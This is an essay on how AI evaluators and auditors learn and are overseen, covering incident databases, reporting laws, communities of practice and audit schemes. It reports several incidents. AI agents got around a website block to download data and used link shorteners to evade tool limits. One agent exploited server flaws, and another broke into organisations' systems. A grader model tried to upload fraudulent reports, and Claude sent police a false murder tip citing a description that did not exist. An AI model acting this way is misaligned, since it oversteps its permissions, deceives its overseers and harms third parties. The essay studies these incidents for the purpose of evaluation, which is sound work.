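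The CVE list holds more than 300,000 short records. CVE-2021-44228, for example, describes a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to keep logs, and gives the affected versions and links to further details. A hospital's security staff can use the record's number to find out whether they run one of those versions, and two people can use it to be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

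AI faults fit this format badly. A computer with an affected version of Log4j has the flaw until somebody installs the fix. A chatbot may leave a stop instruction out of its summary of one letter in 100, then summarise the same letter correctly on a second try. Retraining may make the omission rarer without ending it. A useful record of an AI fault would have to state how often the fault happens and with what kind of input.

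### What exists for AI

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies mainly on news articles that people submit. Editors group the articles about one event under a single number and add a summary and the names of the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and whoever was harmed. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and labels each event as an incident if harm occurred, or a hazard if harm was possible.

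Automation gives the OECD's monitor more entries, but they are less carefully prepared. OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) describes a research finding rather than an event. The finding is that flawed training data can give a model harmful habits. The AI-generated summary is two sentences long, and an evaluator would learn far more from the research itself.

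The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that different countries' databases could be compared and combined. Its form has 29 items, seven of them compulsory. The framework could make good reports easier to search, but it doesn't give people an incentive to write them.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and more useful to an evaluator. It covers 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. The scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so the cases are also worked examples of judging how serious a fault is. METR includes transcripts from its own tests.

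*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes something closer to CVE. Outsiders who found a flaw would fill in a standard form, giving the exact version of the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and an estimate of how common it is. Developers would promise not to sue or ban testers who followed agreed rules, much as the FAA promises not to punish pilots. A coordination centre would pass the report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

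| | Size | Source of reports | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Mostly news articles that people submit | Summary, parties involved, links to articles |
| OECD monitor | Thousands of incidents and hazards | Automatic search of the news | Short AI-generated summary and a label |
| METR's catalogue | 44 incidents | 18 from METR's tests, 24 from public documents, 2 from companies | Severity scores and some full transcripts |
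| Longpre and colleagues' scheme | A proposal | People who find flaws, inside or outside the company | System version, steps to reproduce, estimated frequency |

None of these has ASRS's main strength, a steady flow of confidential reports from people who have just made a mistake. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously come closest.

### What developers must report, and who can read it

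Governments have begun to require incident reports instead of just encouraging them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

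The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under separate rules, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have 15 days to tell a national authority. They have ten days if someone dies, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

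These laws are meant to help regulators, and none gives other evaluators a right to read individual reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined data. This may show that a type of incident is becoming more common, but it will do little to teach anyone to recognize it.

California's definition also excludes most of the incidents an evaluator needs to know about. It covers catastrophic harm, loss of control or theft of a model if it leads to injury or death, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. If the surgery's chatbot omitted a stop instruction and one patient bled, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. ASRS, by contrast, gets much of its value from reports of near misses like the United crew's.

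### Nineteen cases from OpenAI

Evaluators have learned more from what developers chose to publish in 2026. In September, OpenAI released six reports of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

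By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October all dated from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September.

Some of these reports would help an evaluator a lot. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model tried to get hospital bed data from a government website, which blocked it. The model questioned in its written reasoning whether getting around the block was ethical, then did so and downloaded 24 years of data. A second model, which was grading the work, marked some of the responses correct. Evaluators who use a model as a grader can learn from this that the grader needs to see how an agent got its answer,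 and that somebody should check whether it penalises improperly obtained answers. In the case from 6 October, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

OpenAI decides what goes on the page. After journalists exposed another incident, involving a wiki, the company said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared and that its disclosure practices needed to expand, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Evaluators need repeat cases to judge how common a problem is, even if it is natural to omit them when the aim is to describe each type of problem.

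### A false tip about a murder

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a similar report that Anthropic published on 9 October, sorts the behaviour into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The case involving a form attracted the most attention.

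On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reprints the tip. Anthropic acknowledged that the website contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

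The tip went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police found it in their records only after that, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic published its report two days later, without naming the organisations involved. The public knows that the tip went to the Philadelphia police because they issued their own statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covers. The police called the delay unacceptable.

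An evaluator can learn at least three things from the case. ABC News reports that Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Evaluators should therefore test agents with incomplete lists of forbidden acts, to see whether the agents infer the purpose of the list. The tip also referred to a description that did not exist, a kind of invention that a reviewer can catch by looking for the original. Finally, an agent that makes up its own tasks should practise on copies of websites.

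Other evaluators would also want to know how many times Claude had done this exercise, how many other forms it had filled in and what finally drew attention to the tip. Neither ABC News nor Fortune reports any of this. Anthropic says it limited the detail it gave about each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems and because the organisations had asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but Anthropic could publish more once the websites are secure, just as CVE delays details until there is a fix.

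An evaluator who relied on published incidents would also have learned of this one late, 83 days after it happened, even though Anthropic published it within two weeks of finding it. Nobody outside the company could have reported it sooner, because the police did not know an AI had written the tip.

### Incidents without a count of uses

Incident databases contain reported errors but seldom the number of outputs a system produced, which is needed to compare error rates. Suppose one medical chatbot has 12 reported omissions from summarising 1.2 million letters, and another has three from summarising 100,000. The first has four times as many reports but a lower rate, at one per 100,000 letters compared with about one per 33,000.

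Even when a developer publishes the number of transcripts it searched, the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four occasions on which Claude gained access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three, a fourth that it had identified in the meantime, and nothing else as serious. The rate is one in 120 million across all of those transcripts, or one in 2.3 million across the 9.2 million that showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. The rate of one in 47,000 is probably the most useful to someone planning a similar test, though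 it is slightly too low because the first search missed the fourth case.

Developers hold most of these totals. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of an Anthropic document about its Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses. At that rate, a model that gives 100 million responses a day could still produce thousands of cases daily, far more than anyone could write up.

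Tests show how often a model misbehaves more clearly than incident lists do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) when the UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability. The institute had left internet access on and the usual safeguards were off, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But another evaluator could repeat the test with a simulated internet and see whether a newer model does better.

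Databases are also skewed towards the incidents people chose to write about. Of the 24 cases that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic had described more cases in enough detail, so Claude may not have misbehaved seven times as often. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't disclose or never caught. Its own tests found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and it included only the ones it found most interesting.

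News coverage skews the picture further. A false murder tip makes national news, while a line missing from a hospital letter does not, even if such omissions happen every week and harm more people. An auditor who learned about AI failures only from a press-based database would know a lot about rogue agents but little about omissions.

Another problem with tests built from past failures is that developers can fix just the particular case. After October, an evaluator might add police tip forms to a test, and a developer might train its model to avoid them. The next agent could then file a false complaint with a professional regulator about a nurse. Remembering the gap in the instructions would prepare the evaluator better than remembering the police form. Inie and colleagues found much the same among red-teamers, whose strategies outlasted their particular techniques.

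### Turning an incident into an exam question

A database could still supply good training material. For the Philadelphia case, a trainer could make offline copies of 20 websites with forms and have several agents work on them, giving the agents instructions with different gaps. Trainees would read 200 of the resulting transcripts and flag those in which the agent did something its user would not have wanted. This would be a planted-fault test based on a real incident, and it would teach trainees to recognize a general kind of failure because the forms and gaps vary.

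Anthropic has done something similar with one of its break-ins. Its researchers altered the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on the analysis. A full transcript is far more useful for training than a news summary because trainees can look for the moment when the agent went wrong.

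But public cases make poor exam questions, because candidates can read them beforehand and future models may behave well on them after seeing them in training data. Exam writers would need unpublished incidents. Regulators in California and New York will soon hold some, and could remove the names, as ASRS's analysts do, and release the cases to examiners if the law allowed it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether reading incident reports helps evaluators catch more faults. The best evidence so far is one episode. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic might otherwise have taken much longer to look. The episode shows that people can learn from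 a report where to search, but not that reading reports makes them better at searching.

A fairly cheap experiment could answer this question. Researchers could send a monthly digest of incidents to a randomly chosen half of 100 reviewers for six months, then give all 100 the same outputs with 20 planted faults. Ten faults would resemble cases in the digest, and ten would be of kinds not included in it. If the digest's readers caught more of the first ten than the other reviewers did, and as many of the second ten, the database would be worth paying for. If they caught fewer of the second ten, the digest would have narrowed what they looked for.

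## What do practitioners learn from one another that exams do not teach?

A reviewer can learn from an incident digest that a chatbot lost a kidney test result last month. The colleague who found the fault can also explain what made her suspicious, what she tried first and why that didn't work. Exams teach little of this because examiners need questions with settled answers.

### Learning at the edge of the work

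Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger introduced the idea of a community of practice in *Situated Learning* (1991). It is a group of people who do the same work and learn it from one another by doing it and talking about it. According to *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, Wenger later named three things that distinguish such a group from a club or a list of contacts: its members are competent in a shared field, they have relationships through which they help one another, and they build a common stock of stories, tools and ways of handling recurring problems.

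Lave and Wenger drew on studies of apprentices, including tailors in Liberia, midwives in Yucatán and quartermasters in the US Navy. Newcomers started with simple but real jobs at the edge of the work, watched experienced people and took on harder jobs as they improved. Lave and Wenger called this "legitimate peripheral participation". A trainee who marks ordinary summaries beside an experienced nurse would start the same way. In the extracts reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they describe the idea as a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique.

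Lave went further in a chapter of her own, *Situating learning in CoPs*, and argued that mastery is a characteristic of the community. If she is right, a certificate awarded to one person records only part of the skill. A nurse hired away from a good team of reviewers may catch fewer faults without them.

### The photocopier with the wrong error code

In the 1980s, Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, studied the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. Stewart Brand retells the study in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, a draft book chapter. Xerox expected technicians to follow a manual that specified which tests to run and which part to replace, but seldom gave the purpose of a test.

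In one case, Xerox had fitted a copier with an improved circuit board. A short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four parts that control the electrical fields used in copying, would have burned out the old board. The new board survived, but the machine crashed and displayed an error code with many possible causes. The manual's page for that code listed parts to replace but did not mention dicorotrons. Occasionally a second code also appeared, and its page led technicians to the faulty part. Two technicians spent four hours on the problem before they had run the machine long enough to see both codes together. One of them then told colleagues the story so that they would recognise the fault.

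Technicians told stories about strange repairs rather than routine ones, often over breakfast, and a good story earned the teller a reputation. They also passed on ways of looking for faults. Orr watched one technician start with the bad copies in the bin, which pointed to a different problem from the one the customer had reported. An auditor at the surgery could similarly start with the summaries that doctors had corrected.

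Managers defined good service as following the manual, so one technician kept his manual free of notes, in case an inspector saw it, and used a separate cheat sheet for difficult repairs. AI auditors who have to prove that they followed a standard could end up hiding the methods that work best from their inspectors.

### Putting the stories in a database

Orr did not measure whether technicians who talked more repaired machines better. Xerox's researchers later got closer to an answer with Eureka, a database of the technicians' own tips. They built it after technicians who saw their fault-diagnosis program in 1991 said it covered only problems everyone could already fix.

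A technician wrote a tip describing a problem, its cause and the solution. A local expert helped improve it, and other technicians and engineers checked it before publication. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system feared that payment would lead people to write too many poor ones. They asked for each tip to carry its writer's name instead.

In an early French trial, researchers compared 40 technicians who had Eureka with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, the first group was spending about 10% less money on parts and 10% less time on each repair. Brand doesn't say whether the researchers assigned technicians to the groups at random, and the researchers were testing their own system.

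Technicians in Brazil were about to replace a $40,000 machine when they found a tip from Canada suggesting a new 90-cent connector, which fixed it, according to KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*.

Eureka kept less of what local teams knew about their customers. Xerox also had no formal process for adding tips to its manuals. The system spread slowly in the United States, where managers distributed it on CD-ROMs without hands-on training. In Canada, expert technicians had taught their colleagues in person.

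A tip about a copier stays useful until the company changes the machine, but a tip about a chatbot may last only a few weeks. An AI version of the database should therefore date every tip and record how the finder came to suspect the fault, because that may stay useful longer than the tip itself.

### Where AI evaluators meet

AI evaluators have several places to learn from one another, though few offer anything like the technicians' breakfasts.

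| | Who may join | What passes between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum | Organisations that evaluate AI | Shared terms for working with developers |
| International Network | Government institutes | Methods, tools and joint test results |
| DEF CON challenge (2023) | People at the conference | Attempts to break eight companies' models |
| Open-source test tools | Anyone | Code and documentation |
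| AI Evaluation mailing list | Anyone | News, resources and a monthly digest |
| Training programmes | Mostly selected applicants | Exercises, advice and contacts |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, Meridian Labs, SecureBio, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the Collective Intelligence Project. By November 2026 the Forum had twelve members, all organisations, so a freelance red-teamer would presumably have to work for one of them to take part. The Forum has published a standard for independent evaluations and an open letter. Both are about evaluators' dealings with developers, and nobody would learn from them how to find a fault, though members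 may well share such advice in private.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul with people from industry and civil society. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they completed their guidance on automated tests, showed one another their testing tools and discussed their difficulties in evaluating agents.

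Institutes have also run joint exercises, in which they carry out related tests and compare results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the public records of three such exercises, two of which included Kenya. The records could not show whether members that ran no tests, such as Canada, had chosen to specialise in something else or lacked the means. People probably learn the most from arguing about why two teams got different results, and an institute that only reads the final report will miss most of that argument.

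The largest early public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people took 50-minute turns at a laptop, trying to make language models from eight companies produce false claims, biased answers and other failures. They held over 17,000 conversations. The organisers brought in community college students as well as hackers, and published an analysis the following year. The event let beginners try the work, but most had no experienced colleague beside them and no reason to meet again.

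Practitioners can share methods more precisely through free software. Microsoft's red team released PyRIT, a toolkit for attacking AI systems, and the British institute released Inspect, which runs tests. A programmer can copy a test exactly but can seldom learn from the code why its author suspected a fault. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's red team, said she hoped industry researchers would share more with one another, including their techniques.

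Newcomers can join the *AI Evaluation* mailing list without knowing anyone. Some also train at ARENA, a course of several weeks in London that covers how to build evaluations, or at MATS, which pairs selected applicants with experienced researchers. ARENA's exercises are online for anyone to do, but only the people it admits get classmates and teachers.

### How testers question one another

Software testers who disliked multiple-choice exams found other ways to learn. In 1997 Cem Kaner and Brian Lawrence began the Los Altos Workshops on Software Testing, a series of small, invitation-only meetings. A tester described something that happened on a real project, and the others asked questions until they had no more. Their questions drew out the false starts and doubts that speakers usually cut from conference talks. Participants agreed that any of them could publish what they learned there.

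Kaner's Black Box Software Testing courses, which the Association for Software Testing has run online, offer some of this to people without an invitation. In the course on reporting faults, students try to reproduce faults from unconfirmed reports about a real open-source program and review one another's work, so each student sees how several others handled a similar problem. Instructors have to read a lot of written work, so such courses can't take nearly as many people as ISTQB's exam.

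People who review AI outputs could easily copy the format. Twelve of them might check the same 20 summaries, then spend an afternoon discussing the faults that only one or two people caught, with those reviewers explaining what they had noticed. An exam would give those reviewers a higher score, but it wouldn't teach the others how to spot the faults they had missed.

### The same few people

Members of a small community can also share blind spots. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally. Among the remaining 166 or so, the same outside evaluators recurred across developers, and their funding came from a small set of sources, sometimes including the developers themselves. If one laboratory tests five companies' models but never tests them on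 a letter written in Polish, all five may have the same undiscovered fault.

People can also move between developing AI and evaluating it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces staff who moved between AI companies, the charities that fund AI safety work and the Forum's members. The head of one evaluation group, for example, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and run a funder's AI programme. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman adds that the Forum's standard does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers.

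Bak-Coleman is a critic of the Forum, and a map of careers can't show that anyone softened a report. Moving between jobs also spreads skill, because a former developer may know which tests the company skipped. But colleagues who trained at the same company may also have learned to see the same faults as normal. An evaluator who hopes to work there next year also has a reason not to tell a story that would embarrass the company.

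Anyone can book an exam, but people who learn only through colleagues first have to find some willing to teach them, which is hard without contacts. Even apprentices can lack access to skilled work. One group of apprentice butchers in Lave and Wenger's book spent their time wrapping meat where they could not see the experienced cutters. Despite this example, the educationist Mark Tennant criticised Lave and Wenger for neglecting power, access and public accountability in their eagerness to attack formal education.

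### What may evaluators tell one another?

An evaluator who has signed a secrecy agreement may be unable to share the most useful stories. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum and more than 100 signatories ask developers to limit such agreements. Under their proposal, companies could remove material from reports only to protect critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would also be free to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company's staff's. Two reviewers who disagree about a missing line will often learn more from the disagreement than from either report.

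After meeting in San Diego in 2025, the International Network's members listed what evaluators should share as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute then proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It favours openness by default, because others need the methods, settings and uncertainties to interpret a result, repeat it or find its flaws.

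The Canadian institute would withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and detailed accounts of how to get around a model's safeguards, because both could help someone carry out an attack. It says evaluators would also have to hold back a large proportion of any test set to keep it out of later models' training data.

Evaluators have reason to keep such material from developers as well as the public. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside evaluations protect evaluators' privacy poorly.

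The institute suggests giving different details to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. This seems reasonable for a trick that gets a model to provide instructions for a weapon, but red-teamers outside the trusted group get only the public version and so have less to learn from.

Most faults in medical summaries need much less secrecy. Nobody can do much harm by knowing that a chatbot drops instructions to stop a medicine, and knowing it would make doctors safer. The evaluator could publish the fault, the clue that revealed it and two invented letters that show it, while keeping the 500 test letters and patients' real letters private.

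### When the meeting becomes compulsory

A community may lose its habits once it becomes official. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss patients who died or suffered complications and ask what they should have done differently. In the 1980s, the body that accredits American doctors' training began requiring these conferences. Pierluissi and colleagues later compared surgical and internal medicine conferences at four teaching hospitals in *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2003). About two fifths of the surgical cases involved an error that had harmed the patient, but under a fifth of the internal medicine cases did. The internal medicine conferences also spent much more time on invited speakers and less on discussion.

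The comparison suggests that an accreditor can make doctors hold a meeting without getting them to discuss their mistakes. It also suggests that an official requirement need not end the habit of discussing them, since the surgeons kept doing so. The two specialties treat different patients, though, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with candour.

Software testers from the peer workshops helped found the Association for Software Testing, whose conference kept the workshops' long, moderated questioning after each talk. Members risk little by admitting a mistake at the conference, because the association doesn't license anyone or decide who may work.

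When Xerox offered radios to teams of technicians in Colorado, the teams insisted that managers not monitor the conversations, and the district manager agreed. The technicians used the radios to help one another with repairs and to train new colleagues. An AI auditor would be just as wary of describing a missed fault to a professional body that could expel them for it. The body could leave meetings about missed faults to a separate group with no power over members, as the FAA left pilots' safety reports to NASA.

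## Who would admit, pay and discipline AI auditors?

Illinois has made AI audits compulsory before any professional body exists to admit or expel the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden. California and New York ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

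### What Illinois requires of an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an auditor every year if it trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets these conditions, whichever is later. The maker of the surgery's chatbot would almost certainly be too small to be covered. A missing stop instruction is also far from the law's main concern, which is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

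Under the act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". This includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify if it has worked with a specialist laboratory. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The act doesn't specify any standard or exam, or appoint anyone to judge whether an auditor is competent. In practice the developer will judge this, since it chooses the auditor.

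The rules on money are more exact. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, and it can keep an auditor it likes indefinitely.

The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises without taking notes or making copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and lists the audit team's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

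The act penalizes only developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their details with it, but it need not list auditors, and the act gives it no power to inspect their work or bar them. An auditor who signs a careless report on one developer in 2028 could sign another on its competitor in 2029.

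### Eighteen months to find the auditors

Technology trade groups objected that Illinois was requiring audits when no certified auditors or agreed methods existed. The reply is that the 2028 start leaves time to develop both. The many certificates on sale suggest that eighteen months is long enough to write an exam, but it is probably too short to find out whether people who pass can audit well. The first audits can still go ahead without certified auditors, because the act requires competence rather than a certificate.

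The objection about methods is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, accept that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that much of the structure already exists in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside traditional financial audits. The standard distinguishes five roles: the party responsible for what is being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work, the practitioner who gives an opinion and the people who will rely on that opinion. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it benefits if clients believe that the framework is ready.

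This structure would help an auditor of the surgery's chatbot establish that the developer shouldn't both choose the letters and mark the summaries, but it wouldn't tell the auditor which omissions matter. BABL AI concedes this in the rest of its title, where it says that AI assurance needs "the right content".

Illinois partly avoids the problem because each developer must write its own safety framework and comply with it. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model before release, as it promised in its framework, even if experts disagree about the best test. But the less a company promises, the easier the audit is to pass.

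### Britain starts with people

The UK government has no plan for compulsory audits like those in Illinois, but it has thought more about who should do them. Its September 2025 roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, such as a particular test for bias, or accrediting the firms they work for. For the surgery's chatbot, this would mean vouching for the nurse who reads the summaries, for her method of comparing them with the letters, or for the laboratory that employs her.

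Certifying a process would make audits by different firms more alike and might help British firms sell abroad, but it can be slow and expensive. Certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey cited in the roadmap, and the cost put many firms off. An AI test that took as long to certify could be out of date by the time a firm was allowed to advertise it.

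Accrediting firms poses a different problem because there are few standards to accredit them against and the firms do very different kinds of work. UKAS was then running a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems, but this covers only a small part of the market.

The government therefore chose to start with individuals. Certification depends on training, but assurance firms told researchers that they trained auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. The roadmap also warns that it may be premature to set up a regulated industry body and a professional standard at once. It suggests certifying auditing first, because auditing is more mature than the rest of AI assurance. One model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard for security workers and recognises specialisms within the field.

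Besides the code of ethics and the skills framework, the consortium that BCS has led since June 2026 has to map what information auditors need from clients for each type of work. Certification or registration is supposed to come only after these tasks, and by December the consortium was about halfway through its first year, so Illinois may well need its first auditors before Britain has certified any.

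The map of information could be the most useful of the three. At present, an auditor has few grounds to object when a chatbot company says the original letters are confidential. A published list of what such an audit needs would make that refusal look unusual, much as the 1939 rule did when company presidents didn't want auditors to write to their customers. The code of ethics will be weaker while it is voluntary, because an auditor who breaks it can withdraw from it and keep working.

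### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed American proposal. They want every audit report to state how much the auditor had to rely on the developer's unverified claims, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Who audits | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
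| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
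| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, an auditor tests a system from outside, reads some internal documents and mostly believes what the company says about the rest. Price Waterhouse took a somewhat similar approach to McKesson's nonexistent drugs, relying on documents that the client's president controlled. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. AAL-3 gives the auditor authority to examine anything. AAL-4 should convince even a reader who assumes that the company is cheating, such as a rival government checking a treaty.

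Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and the other levels possibly during 2027, if people invested in the technology. The Illinois act does not specify a level of assurance, so readers of the first reports will have to infer it from the auditor's description of the methods.

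They also propose an accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialisms such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). People without accreditation could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis, while a lead auditor took responsibility for the whole audit. This would allow outsiders to contribute if they can find new kinds of fault but would fail an exam. It would also let researchers earn money and gain experience by helping with audits during their studies.

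The proposal's suggested endorsements focus on the largest risks, and none is in medicine. An auditor who held all of them might still not notice that the instruction to stop a blood thinner was missing. A hospital would need to ask for a further endorsement or make sure the team included a nurse.

Under the proposal, a PCAOB-style board would oversee the auditors. It would accredit them, discipline them with fines or loss of accreditation, and write standards subject to government approval. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government department, which matters when AI companies compete for the same people. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This could reveal a wrong conclusion as well as a poor procedure.

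The board would need authority granted by law. Illinois will let developers comply with a national scheme instead of its own if the state judges the federal audit rules at least equivalent.

Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems. They would probably gain work if governments adopted the proposal. They also know better than most people what companies refuse to show evaluators.

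### Factories that chose their own auditors

The proposal leaves open who should pay for most audits. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, businesses that use AI, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible sources of money. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026, but acknowledge that there is little evidence on which source would work best. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

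In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had needed an audit every year since 1996. Auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

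The rules for these auditors included much of what reformers want for AI. Each team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

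The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the experiment's 473 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the researchers' network, compares the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
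| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
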